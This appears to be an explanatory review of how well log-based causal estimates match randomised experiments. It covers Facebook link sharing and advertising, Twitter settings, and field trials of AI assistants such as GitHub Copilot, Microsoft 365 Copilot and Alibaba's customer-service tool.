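In the least popular fifth, adjustment hardly helped. Every log-based estimate was much too high, and using all 3,719 covariates instead of just age and gender made little difference. The estimates diverged only as prior popularity rose, when those from models that included past sharing moved closer to the experimental result.

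The likely reason is that a past behaviour can help only if people differ in it. If almost nobody has ever posted a link from a domain, the same-domain count is zero for nearly everyone, so it can't separate people who are about to take an interest in the site from those who never will. The usual balance check doesn't reveal this problem, because exposed and unexposed users match almost perfectly on a covariate that is zero for nearly all of them.

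This result is why Eckles and Bakshy are cautious about rare and new behaviours. They note that the relevant history may be missing for new products, a problem that also affects people's first uses of an AI assistant. They add that whether the remaining error matters depends on the decision. A relative risk of 7.4 or 8.8 supports the same broad conclusion as 6.8, that seeing a friend's link matters a great deal, but the gap could change whether a marketing campaign appears to pay for itself.

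### How far the result carries

The study averages over more than 11 million links, but posting any of them is much the same act. It takes a few seconds on one platform, and people either do it within a few days or don't. Eckles and Bakshy contrast this with obesity, which may spread among friends through years of small changes in diet and exercise. Using an assistant at work falls between the two, since the habit can take months to form and its effects may show up in several programs.

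The close match for link sharing did not extend to other behaviour on Facebook. In *Estimating peer effects in networks with peer encouragement designs*, Kizilcec, Bakshy and Eckles studied the effects of receiving more likes and comments on one's posts. Observational estimates were higher than the experimental ones for some effects and lower for others. An analyst therefore can't treat log-based estimates as an upper limit, even though they were too high for links.

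How users came to see links may have contributed as much to the near match as the logs did. A user saw a link because a friend had posted it and Facebook's feed displayed it. Users influenced this mainly through their choice of friends and how often they visited the site, and both reflect steady habits that the logs captured well. Few people saw a link because they had already decided to post it. By contrast, Gordon and colleagues found that adjustment failed for Facebook advertisements, which an automated auction selects, and Milli and colleagues found that it failed for Twitter settings, which users choose for themselves, much as they choose whether to open an AI assistant.

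## Facebook advertising and Twitter settings, where adjustment failed

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, such as women aged 18 to 54, and an automated auction decides which of them see the ad. Facebook ranks competing ads by the advertiser's bid, the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, and the ad's quality. Some people therefore see an ad because Facebook predicted they were likely to buy, and many of them would have bought anyway.

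### How the advertising experiments worked

Facebook also lets advertisers run experiments that randomly divide the audience into a test group and a control group. The advertisement enters auctions for both groups, but when it wins one for a control user, Facebook shows the runner-up instead. Control users therefore see what they would have seen if the campaign had never run. Code on the advertiser's website records purchases, registrations and page views, even by people who never clicked on the advertisement.

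Some test users never see the advertisement, so researchers divide the ITT by the share who do to get the ATT. They usually report it as lift, which is the ATT divided by the rate at which exposed users would have acted without the advertisement. If 1.0% of them would have bought without it and 1.2% did buy, the lift is 20%. The researchers discard the control group and compare exposed with unexposed users inside the test group to imitate an advertiser with no experiment.

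Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, did this for 15 American campaigns from 2015, with between 2 million and 140 million users each. They describe three sources of selection. Someone on holiday may neither open Facebook nor shop online. As a campaign proceeds, the delivery system bids more for the kinds of people who have been buying. A rival advertiser that bids heavily for mothers leaves fewer mothers to see everyone else's advertisements. Competition can also bias an estimate downwards, for instance when a company selling a complementary product outbids the advertiser for its most likely customers.

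The researchers added covariates in four stages. They began with Facebook's own records, such as age, number of friends and days active. They then added census data for the user's postcode, followed by a measure of how much the user had scrolled through Facebook in the previous week. The last covariate was a score that Facebook computes from thousands of behaviours to find people who resemble an advertiser's customers. The table shows the estimated lift in purchases for five of the campaigns.

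| Campaign | Test users exposed | Experiment | Naive | Matched on age and gender | Stratified, all covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 30% | 217% | 116% | 94% |
| 4 | 37% | 73% | 316% | 222% | 99% |
| 5 | 30% | 450% | 678% | 511% | 306% |
| 9 | 6.6% | 2.4% | 4,074% | 3,414% | 1,724% |
| 15 | 81% | 2.4% | 126% | 26% | −13% |

In campaign 4, stratifying and then running a regression within each band gave 74%, almost exactly the experimental figure. But other methods using the same covariates gave anything from 37% to 100%, and an advertiser without an experiment could not have known which to believe. In campaign 15, stratification removed 88% of the bias, but the estimate still had the wrong sign, so the advertiser would have concluded that the campaign reduced sales.

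In seven of the fourteen campaigns with purchase data, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. The methods were more accurate for registrations and visits to particular pages. People rarely found those pages without the advertisement, so the methods had little other activity to credit to it by mistake.

Balance checks did not reveal the problem, because the adjusted groups matched well on the recorded covariates in every campaign. The researchers therefore simulated a missing covariate and calculated how informative it would have to be to close the gap between the adjusted and randomised estimates. In campaign 4, a covariate about as informative as the census data would have been enough. In campaign 9, it would have needed between five and ten times the explanatory power of all the recorded covariates combined.

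### A larger test with over 5,000 covariates

Gordon and Zettelmeyer had picked the 15 campaigns themselves, and perhaps better data or newer algorithms would have succeeded. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon and colleagues repeated the test on a random sample of 563 large experiments that American advertisers began between November 2019 and March 2020. Some experiments had several pairs of test and control groups, and most measured several outcomes, so the sample contains 663 pairs and 1,673 comparisons. The median experiment had 7.4 million users, with 90% in the test group, and 77% of test users saw the advertisement.

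This time the researchers had more than 5,000 covariates, including thousands of declared interests, activity over the previous 28 or 84 days, and up to a month of each user's past actions on the advertiser's website. The covariates also included Facebook's estimate of how likely the user was to act after seeing the advertisement, which partly determines who wins an ad auction. The researchers estimated propensity scores with neural networks, then used both stratification into 100 bands and double machine learning.

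Marketers group outcomes by how close they are to a sale. Upper-funnel outcomes include viewing a product page, mid-funnel ones include adding a product to a basket, and lower-funnel ones include purchases and registrations. In the January 2022 version of their paper, Gordon and colleagues reported that double machine learning had median absolute errors in lift of 115, 107 and 62 percentage points for the three groups, when the median true lifts were 28%, 19% and 6%. The abstract of their 2023 journal article repeats these figures. The table uses a September 2022 revision, in which some of the figures differ slightly.

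| Outcome | Median lift, experiment | Median lift, double machine learning | Median lift, stratification | Median error, double machine learning | Median error, stratification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper funnel | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 points | 128 points |
| Mid-funnel | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 points | 152 points |
| Lower funnel | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 points | 56 points |

For double machine learning, the median errors are larger than the gaps between the median lifts, partly because some estimates were too high and others too low. Among lower-funnel outcomes with a true lift of around 4%, the median estimate from double machine learning was −7%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from −62% to 41%. Because the errors varied so widely, an advertiser couldn't correct an estimate by subtracting the typical error.

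Double machine learning had a smaller error than the naive estimate in about four-fifths of the comparisons, but it cut the error by more than 80% in only 20% of upper-funnel comparisons, 42% of mid-funnel ones and 31% of lower-funnel ones. In three-quarters of all comparisons, its estimate differed from the experimental result by more than chance would explain.

Both methods were more accurate when campaigns sought new customers than when they targeted people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser. They were also more accurate when few people would have acted without the advertisement, but the average errors remained high even in these cases.

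The errors for advertising and link sharing differ less when both are measured on the same scale. Lift is relative risk minus one, so the link-sharing estimate of 7.4 is a lift of 640%, compared with a true lift of 580%. The error of about 60 percentage points is similar to the median error for lower-funnel advertising outcomes. If we instead convert the median advertising lifts to relative risks, the double machine learning estimates are 42%, 34% and 18% too high for upper-, middle- and lower-funnel outcomes, compared with 10% for link sharing.

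Much of the difference therefore comes from the size of the true effects. Seeing a link had such a large effect that a moderate leftover bias hardly changed the conclusion. The same bias can be larger than the effect of an advertisement that raises purchases by 5%. An office assistant's effects may often be small too, like the estimated effect on finished documents in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial.

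### What the advertising logs left out

Gordon and colleagues believe the failure was more a "data problem" than a "model problem". To correct for the selection, an analyst would have to model the probabilities, each time a user could see the advertisement, that it enters the auction, that it wins, and that it then appears on the user's screen.

Facebook did not keep the records needed for this adjustment. Its prediction of whether a user will act changes throughout a campaign, but the researchers had only the prediction from the first auction in which the system considered that user. Most of their other covariates dated from the Sunday before the campaign. Advertising platforms regularly record which advertisement won, but also storing the losing ones and each user's data at the time of every auction would be extremely expensive, because there are billions of auctions a day.

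This explanation is plausible, though the researchers couldn't test it by adding the missing records. They point to work by Tunuguntla, who built a separate bidding system, kept the details of each bid, and recovered the result of one randomised experiment. *Auction Throttling and Causal Inference of Online Advertising Effects* (Gui, Nair and Niu, 2021) instead uses the fact that some platforms randomly keep advertisers out of auctions so that their budgets last. It estimates the effect of a campaign on an e-commerce site as a lift of 110%, where naive methods gave 600%. Gui, Nair and Niu judged the lower figure more plausible, but this is weaker support than agreement with a holdout would be.

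More complete logs could also eliminate the overlap between exposed and unexposed users. If software chose who saw an advertisement by a fixed rule, and the analyst had all the data the rule used, every propensity score would be 0 or 1, and no exposed user would have a comparable unexposed user. Adjustment requires exposure to depend partly on chance factors unrelated to buying, such as whether the advertiser's daily budget has just run out or whether the user scrolls far enough down the page. Ideally, the logs would record every influence on exposure that is related to purchases and omit only these chance factors.

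### Twitter users who changed a setting

Milli and colleagues studied four Twitter features that were on by default but that users could switch off. In each experiment, a control group never had the feature, while the test group had it unless they opted out. Between 1% and 10% of the test group did so. The observational estimates compared people in the test group who kept the feature with those who opted out.

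| Feature | Outcome | Effect in the experiment | Adjusted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised push notifications | Minutes on Twitter | Increase | Decrease |
| Personalised email notifications | Minutes on Twitter | Increase | Decrease |
| Timeline ranked by an algorithm | Minutes on the timeline | Increase | Decrease |
| Filter for low-quality notifications | Blocks of strangers who mention the user | Decrease | Decrease, 2.5 to 5 times too large |

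Exact matching, regression and propensity-score weighting all failed to recover the right sign for the first three features. After weighting, nearly all the covariates differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations between the groups, a stricter standard than Netflix's 0.2. An analyst with only the logs would have seen a well-balanced comparison and could have advised Twitter to turn off notifications to keep people on the site.

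A made-up example shows how the estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose people who keep the ranked timeline spend 30 minutes a day on it and would spend 28 minutes on an unranked one, while people who opt out spend 35 minutes on the unranked one. Ranking adds two minutes for those who keep it, but comparing the two groups suggests that it subtracts five, because the people who opted out spend more time on an unranked timeline than the others would.

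Milli and colleagues offer two explanations for such a difference. People who opt out may be the minority who prefer an unpersonalised Twitter and use it more once they have it. Or they may be "power users", who know the settings well and spend a lot of time on the site for other reasons. The researchers adjusted for signs of being a power user, such as account age and follower count, but could not rule out this second explanation. For the quality filter, they suggest that people who opt out may already receive more low-quality notifications, and so have more strangers to block.

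The benchmark for the timeline is less reliable than the others. People can switch between the ranked and unranked timelines, so the researchers kept only those who visited Twitter and used only one throughout the period. Control users always had the unranked timeline, so this rule removed switchers only from the test group, and the remaining groups may no longer have been fully comparable. The two notification experiments did not have this problem and showed the same pattern.

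### The "Catch-22"

Milli and colleagues argue that adjustment may be at odds with the reasons for giving users a choice at all. Their argument has four steps:

1. Platforms let people choose because human preferences are too complex for anyone to model adequately.
2. People tend to choose the setting that gives them a better experience, and a better experience leads them to spend more time on the platform. Their preferences therefore affect both the choice and the outcome.
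3. Adjustment works only if the analyst has accounted for everything that affects both.
4. The analyst therefore needs an adequate model of users' preferences, and the lack of one was the reason for offering the choice.

They say this is not a formal contradiction, and they exempt methods that avoid confounding by design, such as comparing people just above and just below a cut-off.

In *Comments on "Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms"*, Horta Ribeiro (2022) objected that a methodological flaw explains the poor estimates, and that the broader conclusion confuses causal inference with prediction. This distinction weakens the last step of the argument. A platform must predict how a person will respond in order to pick the best setting for them, but an analyst estimating the average effect on people who keep a feature needs unconfoundedness. That is less demanding because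 the reasons for a choice can go unrecorded if they are unrelated to the outcome. If someone turns off the ranked timeline because a friend mentioned the setting, the analyst doesn't need to know about the friend. An analyst who could predict every choice perfectly would have no overlap and could not make the comparison.

Young and Dillon's study of a Windows feature is a partial counterexample. Owners who turned the feature on themselves used their devices about 42% more than owners who didn't, so they were clearly a selected group. Adjustment still recovered the effect on general performance, but it failed for the outcome the feature was meant to change. Self-selection therefore doesn't always make adjustment fail. It may be most harmful when the outcome is closely tied to people's reasons for choosing, as time on Twitter probably is to liking an unranked timeline.

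The Twitter results can't show how much adjustment would improve with better logs, because the study's covariates were so limited. There were only twelve, and exact matching used just three. Most of the twelve described the account, such as whether it had a profile picture, was verified or allowed personalised advertisements. The only measures of behaviour over time were lifetime totals of tweets, followers and accounts followed.

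Milli and colleagues explain why they did not use recent activity. An analyst can count someone's tweets in the week before they opt out, but people who never opt out have no such week. An analyst could assign each of them another person's opt-out date, but by then the feature would already have influenced both people's behaviour. The lifetime totals may have the same problem, since notifications that bring people back to Twitter could also lead them to tweet more.

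Basic profile and activity measures also removed too little of the bias in the link-sharing study. An analyst with covariates like those in the Twitter study should therefore expect a poor estimate, whether or not the Catch-22 argument is right. Testing that argument would require detailed records from before each feature was introduced, such as how often each person opened Twitter and how they responded to ordinary notifications.

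### Why the results differ between platforms

The three cases differ in who decides exposure, how closely recorded past behaviour matches the outcome, how many people go without the treatment, and whether the logs record what drove selection.

| | Facebook links | Facebook advertisements | Twitter settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides exposure | A friend posts the link and the feed displays it | An auction that favours likely buyers | The user |
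| Closest record of past behaviour | Six months of posting links from the same website | Up to a month of actions on the advertiser's website | Lifetime number of tweets |
| Who goes without | Almost all pairs of users and links | 23% of the test group in the median experiment | 1% to 10% of users |
| Did the logs contain the main causes of selection? | Largely, for popular websites | Probably not | Probably not |

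An auction that favours likely buyers ties exposure to the outcome much more directly than a friend's decision to post a link does. On Twitter, exposure could also depend on something close to the outcome, because users had the feature by default and could switch it off if they disliked it.

The advertising logs contained the right kind of past behaviour, but covered a month at most. Few people buy from any one company in a month, so this record was probably zero for nearly everyone. In the link study, the same-website count had the same weakness for rarely shared sites, and adjustment failed there too. The larger advertising study suggests that even 5,000 covariates are not enough if they omit the reasons for exposure.

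When few people go without a treatment, any peculiarity of that small group carries over into the estimate, because each member has to represent many treated users. If 2% of users opt out, each represents an average of 49 who did not. In the larger advertising study, errors tended to be bigger when more of the test group had seen the advertisement. But the earlier study's worst estimates were for campaign 9, even though 93% of its test group never saw the advertisement. Gordon and colleagues suspect that showing it to so few people let the delivery system pick out those most likely to respond.

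The evidence is strongest that the contents of the logs affect how well adjustment works, because researchers could add covariates while keeping the people, treatment and outcome the same. For links, adding covariates brought the estimate close to the experimental result. In campaign 4, using all the covariates instead of only age and gender cut the estimated lift from 222% to 99%, but the true lift was 73%. The evidence that it matters who decides exposure and how many people are unexposed is weaker, because it comes mainly from comparing campaigns and platforms that differed in many other ways.

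## Randomised studies of deployed AI assistants

Companies have also withheld AI assistants at random, usually for a few weeks or months before giving them to everyone. A log-based estimate of an assistant's effect would have to match the results of these trials. Some of the results are very imprecise, though, and the trials have become harder to run as people have grown attached to the tools.

### GitHub Copilot, 2022 to 2023

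Cui and colleagues analysed three randomised trials of GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as a developer typed. The employers ran them to decide how widely to adopt the tool, and each adapted the design to its own constraints. Microsoft randomly chose about half of 1,746 developers, some individually and some in whole teams, and emailed them an invitation to sign up. Accenture randomly chose 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia and gave them training and encouragement as well. An unnamed electronics manufacturer could not postpone its launch for long, so it randomised only the order in which teams got access, and every team had it within about six weeks.

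The main outcome was the number of completed tasks, which the researchers measured by counting pull requests. In a pull request, a developer submits code for colleagues to review and add to a larger project.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in the analysis | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| Trial period | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | July to Dec 2023 | Sept to Oct 2023 |
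| Weekly pull requests per developer before the trial | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Effect of the offer (standard error) | 3.9% (3.8) | 9.4% (9.7) | – |
| Effect of use (standard error) | 27.4% (12.9) | 17.9% (18.7) | 54.0% (42.6) |

Across the three trials, developers who used Copilot completed 26.08% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. In the version later published in *Management Science*, Cui and colleagues add a caution that results vary across the trials.

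The total of 4,867 developers makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The average weights each trial by its precision (one over the squared standard error), which gives Microsoft 64% of the weight, Accenture 30% and the manufacturer 6%. The manufacturer supplied more than three-fifths of the developers, but its late teams waited so briefly for access that their data provide little information about Copilot's effect.

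Microsoft's trial lost precision because few of the invited developers signed up before the reminders in February 2023. Over the first 29 weeks, the estimated effect was 3.9% for the offer and 22% for use. The ratio implies that the two groups' adoption rates differed by only about 18 percentage points on average. Dividing by this difference raised the standard error from 3.8 points for the offer to 22 points for use, as large as the estimate. A trial with 18% take-up needs about 30 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.18²) to match the precision of a trial in which everybody uses the tool.

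Another problem was that each developer's weekly count of completed pull requests was mostly noise, because Microsoft's developers completed none in 63% of weeks and Accenture's completed none in 87%.

Cui and colleagues recovered some precision by giving more weight to weeks in which the two groups differed most in adoption, such as those in March 2023. They used this weighting to estimate the effects of use in the table. They could also use data from after Microsoft opened Copilot to the control group, because those developers were slow to catch up. In January 2024, 64.0% of them had tried it, compared with 75.6% of the developers whom Microsoft invited first. A trial that ends early can therefore still provide some useful data. But if Copilot improved over time, the weighted estimate mainly describes the versions available when the groups differed most.

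A fourth trial failed for reasons unrelated to AI. Accenture began it in April 2023 and laid off 19,000 employees the same month, including 42% of the participants. Microsoft then kept incomplete records of who used Copilot. Among the remaining 204 developers, Cui and colleagues estimate that using Copilot reduced pull requests by 39%, with a standard error of 37 points. They leave this trial out of their main average because of the missing records, and including it lowers the overall effect from 26% to 21%. The exclusion is defensible, but both averages are worth considering because nobody had registered an analysis plan before the trials and this was the only one with a negative estimate for completed tasks.

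Copilot's effects on the quality of work were mixed. At Accenture, Copilot users compiled their code almost twice as often, but the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 17%, perhaps because developers accepted suggestions and then ran the code to look for errors. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of users' pull requests, but the other measures of quality did not clearly change.

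These effect sizes are now mostly of historical interest. METR reports that open-source developers increasingly adopted agents such as Claude Code and Codex during 2025. A developer can give one of these agents a whole task and work on something else in the meantime, which the 2022 autocomplete tool did not allow.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

When the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial began in September 2023, each firm could buy at most 300 licences. Firms recruited at least twice as many workers as they had licences to assign at random. Most staff had to go without a licence anyway, so random assignment was little burden on the firms. However, the participants worked at firms eager to try the tool, and the firms may have picked people likely to enjoy it.

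The published figures have changed as the study has grown. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) covered just over 6,000 workers at 56 firms. An April 2025 summary by Dillon and colleagues estimated that workers with access saved 1.4 hours a week on email, and those who used the tool saved 3 hours. With all 66 firms included, the estimates became 1.3 hours for workers with access and 3.6 hours for regular users, whose email time fell by 31%.

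The gap between 1.3 and 3.6 hours comes from how the researchers defined use. The 1.3 hours is an average over everyone assigned a licence, including the tenth who never opened Copilot and many who seldom did. Weekly use peaked at 55% of licence holders when they first got access and settled at about 37% in the last two months. Only 1.6% used it every week. The 3.6 hours is the estimated effect on regular users. The researchers calculated it by dividing the 1.3 hours by the difference between the two groups in the share of workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Dividing 1.3 by 3.6 gives a difference of about 36 percentage points.

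If the researchers had instead counted anyone who opened Copilot once as a user, take-up would have been about 90% and the estimated effect of use about 1.4 hours. Both estimates use the same randomised comparison, but the 3.6-hour estimate assumes that occasional users saved no time. If 36% of licence holders were regular users, 54% were occasional users, and each occasional user saved an hour a week, occasional users would account for 0.54 of the 1.3 hours saved per licence holder. Each regular user would then have saved about 2.1 hours.

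The researchers also estimated the effect over the second half of the trial, when 80% of licence holders used Copilot at some point. These users spent two fewer hours a week on email. A company comparing an estimate from its logs with a trial like this one would have to define users the same way in both. If it counted everyone who had ever opened the assistant and estimated a reduction of 3.6 hours, the apparent match with the trial would be a coincidence, because the comparable figure is 1.4 hours.

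Workers used Copilot most often in Teams, where it can summarise meetings, but the trial detected no change in the average time they spent there. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* explains that the average can hide opposing effects, since better summaries might let people skip meetings or might make meetings useful enough to hold more of them. Among the first 56 firms, equal numbers had significant falls and significant rises in meeting time. A holdout large enough to estimate the average effect precisely could still miss such opposing changes.

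### Training and encouragement change who uses the tool

Workers' use of Copilot in the Microsoft 365 trial ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. A worker's firm explained 26% of the variation in use, more than twice as much as the worker's earlier activity in Outlook, Teams and Word. Some firms held introductory training sessions, and managers may have differed in how they promoted the tool. The researchers could not separate these influences, so the measured effect of access includes whatever help each firm provided.

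Encouragement also affects which people take up the offer. Cui and colleagues suggest that some Accenture developers adopted GitHub Copilot mainly to satisfy their managers, and take-up at Accenture passed 60% within a couple of months. Microsoft invited developers with a simple email, which left them freer to adopt the tool only if they expected it to help. This could explain why the estimated effect of use was higher at Microsoft, although the difference is well within the margin of error.

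Two companies could run perfect holdouts of the same assistant and estimate different effects of use, because a heavily promoted launch draws in reluctant people whose gains may be small. This is one reason to evaluate a log-based estimate only against a holdout from the same launch.

### Alibaba's customer-service assistant

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a much more precise trial on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Customer-service agents there handle refunds, exchanges and late deliveries by text chat, often in several chats at once. The AI assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. An agent could send the suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

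Alibaba randomly gave the assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 agents for four weeks in January and February 2024. All of them had been in the job for less than a year. Of the agents with access, 17.9% never used a suggestion and 6.2% used one in every chat. On an average day, an agent with access used the assistant in 29% of chats. Newer agents and those with lower customer ratings used it more, and agents used it less when handling many chats at once.

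The keenest users already had lower ratings, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would be biased against the assistant. An analyst might conclude that it annoyed customers. Ni and colleagues avoided this bias by using the random assignment to estimate the effects of both access and use.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the customer's problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
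| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Access changed chat length by about five seconds in a chat of nearly eight minutes. Ni and colleagues could detect such a small change because agents handle chats all day and the data covered 2.56 million chats. Most developers in the GitHub Copilot trials, by contrast, went weeks without a pull request. The number of people in a trial is therefore a poor guide to its precision if the outcome is rare for each person.

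Customers gave higher ratings but came back with the same problem just as often. The assistant did not change what agents could offer, so it could speed up a conversation without helping to resolve the problem. If Alibaba had measured only ratings, or only return visits, it would have reached a different view of the tool's value.

The last column of the table involves some extrapolation. It estimates the effect of an agent going from using the assistant in no chats to using it in all of them. Few agents used it that much, so the estimate assumes that each extra chat with the assistant adds about the same benefit. Ni and colleagues also checked the exclusion restriction by looking at agents who had access but never used the assistant. These agents showed no significant change, which suggests that access alone had little effect.

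Ni and colleagues then divided the agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial. Access raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth and reduced them by 0.28 points for the highest-rated fifth. When they used the assistant, the highest-rated agents took longer to reply and spent more time in other chats, which might explain the drop in their ratings.

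These two estimates deserve more caution than the averages. An agent can land in the bottom fifth partly because of an unlucky month, and would then tend to recover without help. Among agents in the bottom fifth who had access, ratings rose from 2.18 to 2.98, or 0.80 points. The estimated effect of the assistant is just as large, which would mean that none of the rise was natural recovery. Some of the decline in the top fifth may likewise have happened because those agents had been lucky earlier. The overall effect avoids this problem because random assignment spread lucky and unlucky agents evenly between the two groups.

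Alibaba gave the assistant to every agent the day after the four-week trial ended. Use was still rising, so the trial results may understate how much agents would come to rely on it. The rollout also left no control group for testing whether chats stayed faster.

### When people refuse to go without

Withholding the assistant for longer can be difficult. At Microsoft, ten developers in the control group obtained GitHub Copilot before the trial ended. That was too few to distort the result much, but the trial ended early because others asked for Copilot too.

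In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. It began a second trial that August with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

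Some developers declined to join METR's trial, and participants left out tasks that they expected AI to speed up greatly. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Random assignment cannot correct for this, because it applies only to the people and tasks that enter the trial.

Other developers submitted tasks but left some unfinished when those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks in this group. This is a more serious problem for the comparison because it happens after randomisation and removes tasks only from the no-AI group. If developers abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make work without AI look faster than it was.

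If developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up most, METR probably underestimated the time AI saved. But METR's earlier trial had shown that developers' estimates of their own speedup can be quite unreliable, so the tasks they refused to do without AI may not be exactly the ones where it helped most. METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also played a part.

The newer tools also made time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, then struggled to say how long the original task had taken. Others attempted different kinds of tasks when they had AI, or said that the quality of their work, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether AI was allowed. Hours per task would not capture these differences even if everyone had followed the rules.

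METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving developers fixed tasks so that they cannot withhold any. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from choosing tasks with the random assignment in mind, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the comparison would be less precise. METR also plans to study records of developers' unrestricted AI use.

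## Estimates from assistant usage logs without randomisation

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) uses Microsoft's logs to measure GitHub Copilot's effect on the company's engineers. The engineers already had Copilot, and the researchers ruled out a randomised trial partly because taking it away from some of them would measure the harm of losing it, which may differ from the benefit of having it.

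In *Evolving with AI* (2026), the number of characters that developers typed grew by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 a month among non-users, but some of that gap could be selection bias. To reduce this bias, researchers have compared AI users with similar non-users, adopters' actual output with their predicted output, and each person's behaviour in different weeks.

### Companion chatbots and matched non-users

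*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* uses propensity scores to estimate how Replika, a chatbot that people talk to as a friend or partner, affects what its users write on Reddit. The researchers identified 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the site's largest Replika forum. They treated each person's first post or comment in any Replika forum as the start of use, and collected what that person wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

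One comparison group posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and another about voice assistants such as Alexa. The third, drawn from forums about films and cute animals, did not post about AI assistants. Comparing Replika users with ChatGPT users helps separate the effect of a companion from whatever draws people to chatbots in general. People in the film and animal forums had no start date, so the researchers assigned each of them a random day on which they had posted, matching the overall spread of the Replika users' start dates.

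The propensity model used four kinds of covariates: how often people posted, the 500 most common words, their use of words in psychological categories such as emotion, and how often their posts expressed states such as grief, loneliness or depression. The researchers dropped people with extreme propensity scores and any band with too few people to compare, which left 70 of the 100 bands and 1,984 Replika users. The largest imbalance on any covariate fell from 0.42 to 0.23 standard deviations, which is below the researchers' limit of 0.25 but above Netflix's limit of 0.2.

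The table shows how much more or less often Replika users' posts expressed each state than the matched groups' posts did, according to software that classified posts by their wording.

| State | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice-assistant users | Compared with people who did not post about AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91% | +106% | +63% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +52% | +28% | +38% |
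| Depression | +6% | No clear difference | +15% |
| Anxiety | No clear difference | −20% | No clear difference |

Replika users also used 10% to 13% more language about other people, which the researchers count as a benefit.

The researchers then applied difference-in-differences, which subtracts the comparison group's change over time from the users' change. This removes fixed differences between the groups, including those the logs don't record, as long as the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Expressions of loneliness and suicidal thoughts again rose relative to all three comparison groups. Expressions of depression did too, although matching alone had shown no clear difference in depression relative to voice-assistant users.

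These results agree about loneliness, but they don't establish that Replika caused it. One forum member wrote about losing friends and asked whether Replika could help with the loneliness. For someone like that, growing loneliness led to using the chatbot. The covariates average a person's earlier posts, so they would dilute a change in the last few weeks before the person started using Replika. Difference-in-differences wouldn't remove the resulting bias either, because it only removes differences that stay fixed over time.

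The start dates may also be too late, because some people may have used Replika for months before they posted about it. Their "earlier" posts would then already reflect its effects. The researchers acknowledge that the study "cannot establish a true causality" and that other events in people's lives may have influenced the results.

### Matched organisations, projects and developers

Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, studied Security Copilot, a Microsoft assistant that summarises security incidents for analysts. They matched 378 organisations that had adopted it with similar ones that had not, and compared how the two groups changed. By the third month, adopters' incidents were an estimated 68% less likely to reopen after being marked as resolved. This estimate excludes organisations that reopened more than 80% of their incidents. With them included,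 the estimated reduction is 19%, which could be due to chance.

Bono and colleagues matched organisations on characteristics such as industry, country and the number of licences they held for Microsoft's security products. These covariates don't show what else an organisation was doing when it adopted the assistant. For example, a security department whose budget grows might buy Security Copilot, hire more analysts and pay for training at the same time, and the estimated effect of the assistant would then include the effects of the hiring and training. The researchers therefore call their results associations. They add that the organisations willing to pay for the tool are probably the ones that gain most from it, so even a correct estimate for adopters would be too high for everyone else.

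He, Miller and colleagues (2026) used a more detailed record of past behaviour in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*. They studied 806 open-source projects that had added a settings file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Their propensity model included each project's monthly activity over the previous six months, so it could distinguish a growing project from a shrinking one with the same total. Projects made an estimated 55% more commits (saved batches of changes to the code) in the first month after adoption and 15% more in the second. The average gain over the whole period was 3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

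A project's history doesn't show why its developers set up Cursor in a particular month. If they did so at the start of a burst of work, the burst would look like a short-lived effect of the tool. He et al. checked whether adopters were already pulling ahead between six and two months before adoption, and found no sign of it. That check can't detect a change that began in the month of adoption.

The propensity model's accuracy also offers little reassurance. Given one project that adopted the assistant and one that didn't, the model assigned the adopter the higher score 83% to 91% of the time. This shows that the two groups differed a great deal, but not that the model captured every difference that mattered. He and colleagues say perfect matching is "generally impossible" in their setting because team practices and developers' expertise may affect both adoption and output.

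Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tried to rule out such bursts in a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Someone who starts using a coding tool is coding that day, while a typical non-user may not be. The researchers therefore chose comparison developers who were similarly active on the equivalent date and over the previous 12 weeks. They also applied the same analysis to coding tools without AI, where a large apparent effect would suggest that people tend to start using new tools when they are busy.

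The comparison developers came from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI use it privately. This keeps hidden AI users out of the comparison group, but anything else that made coding activity grow faster in the later year would count as an effect of AI.

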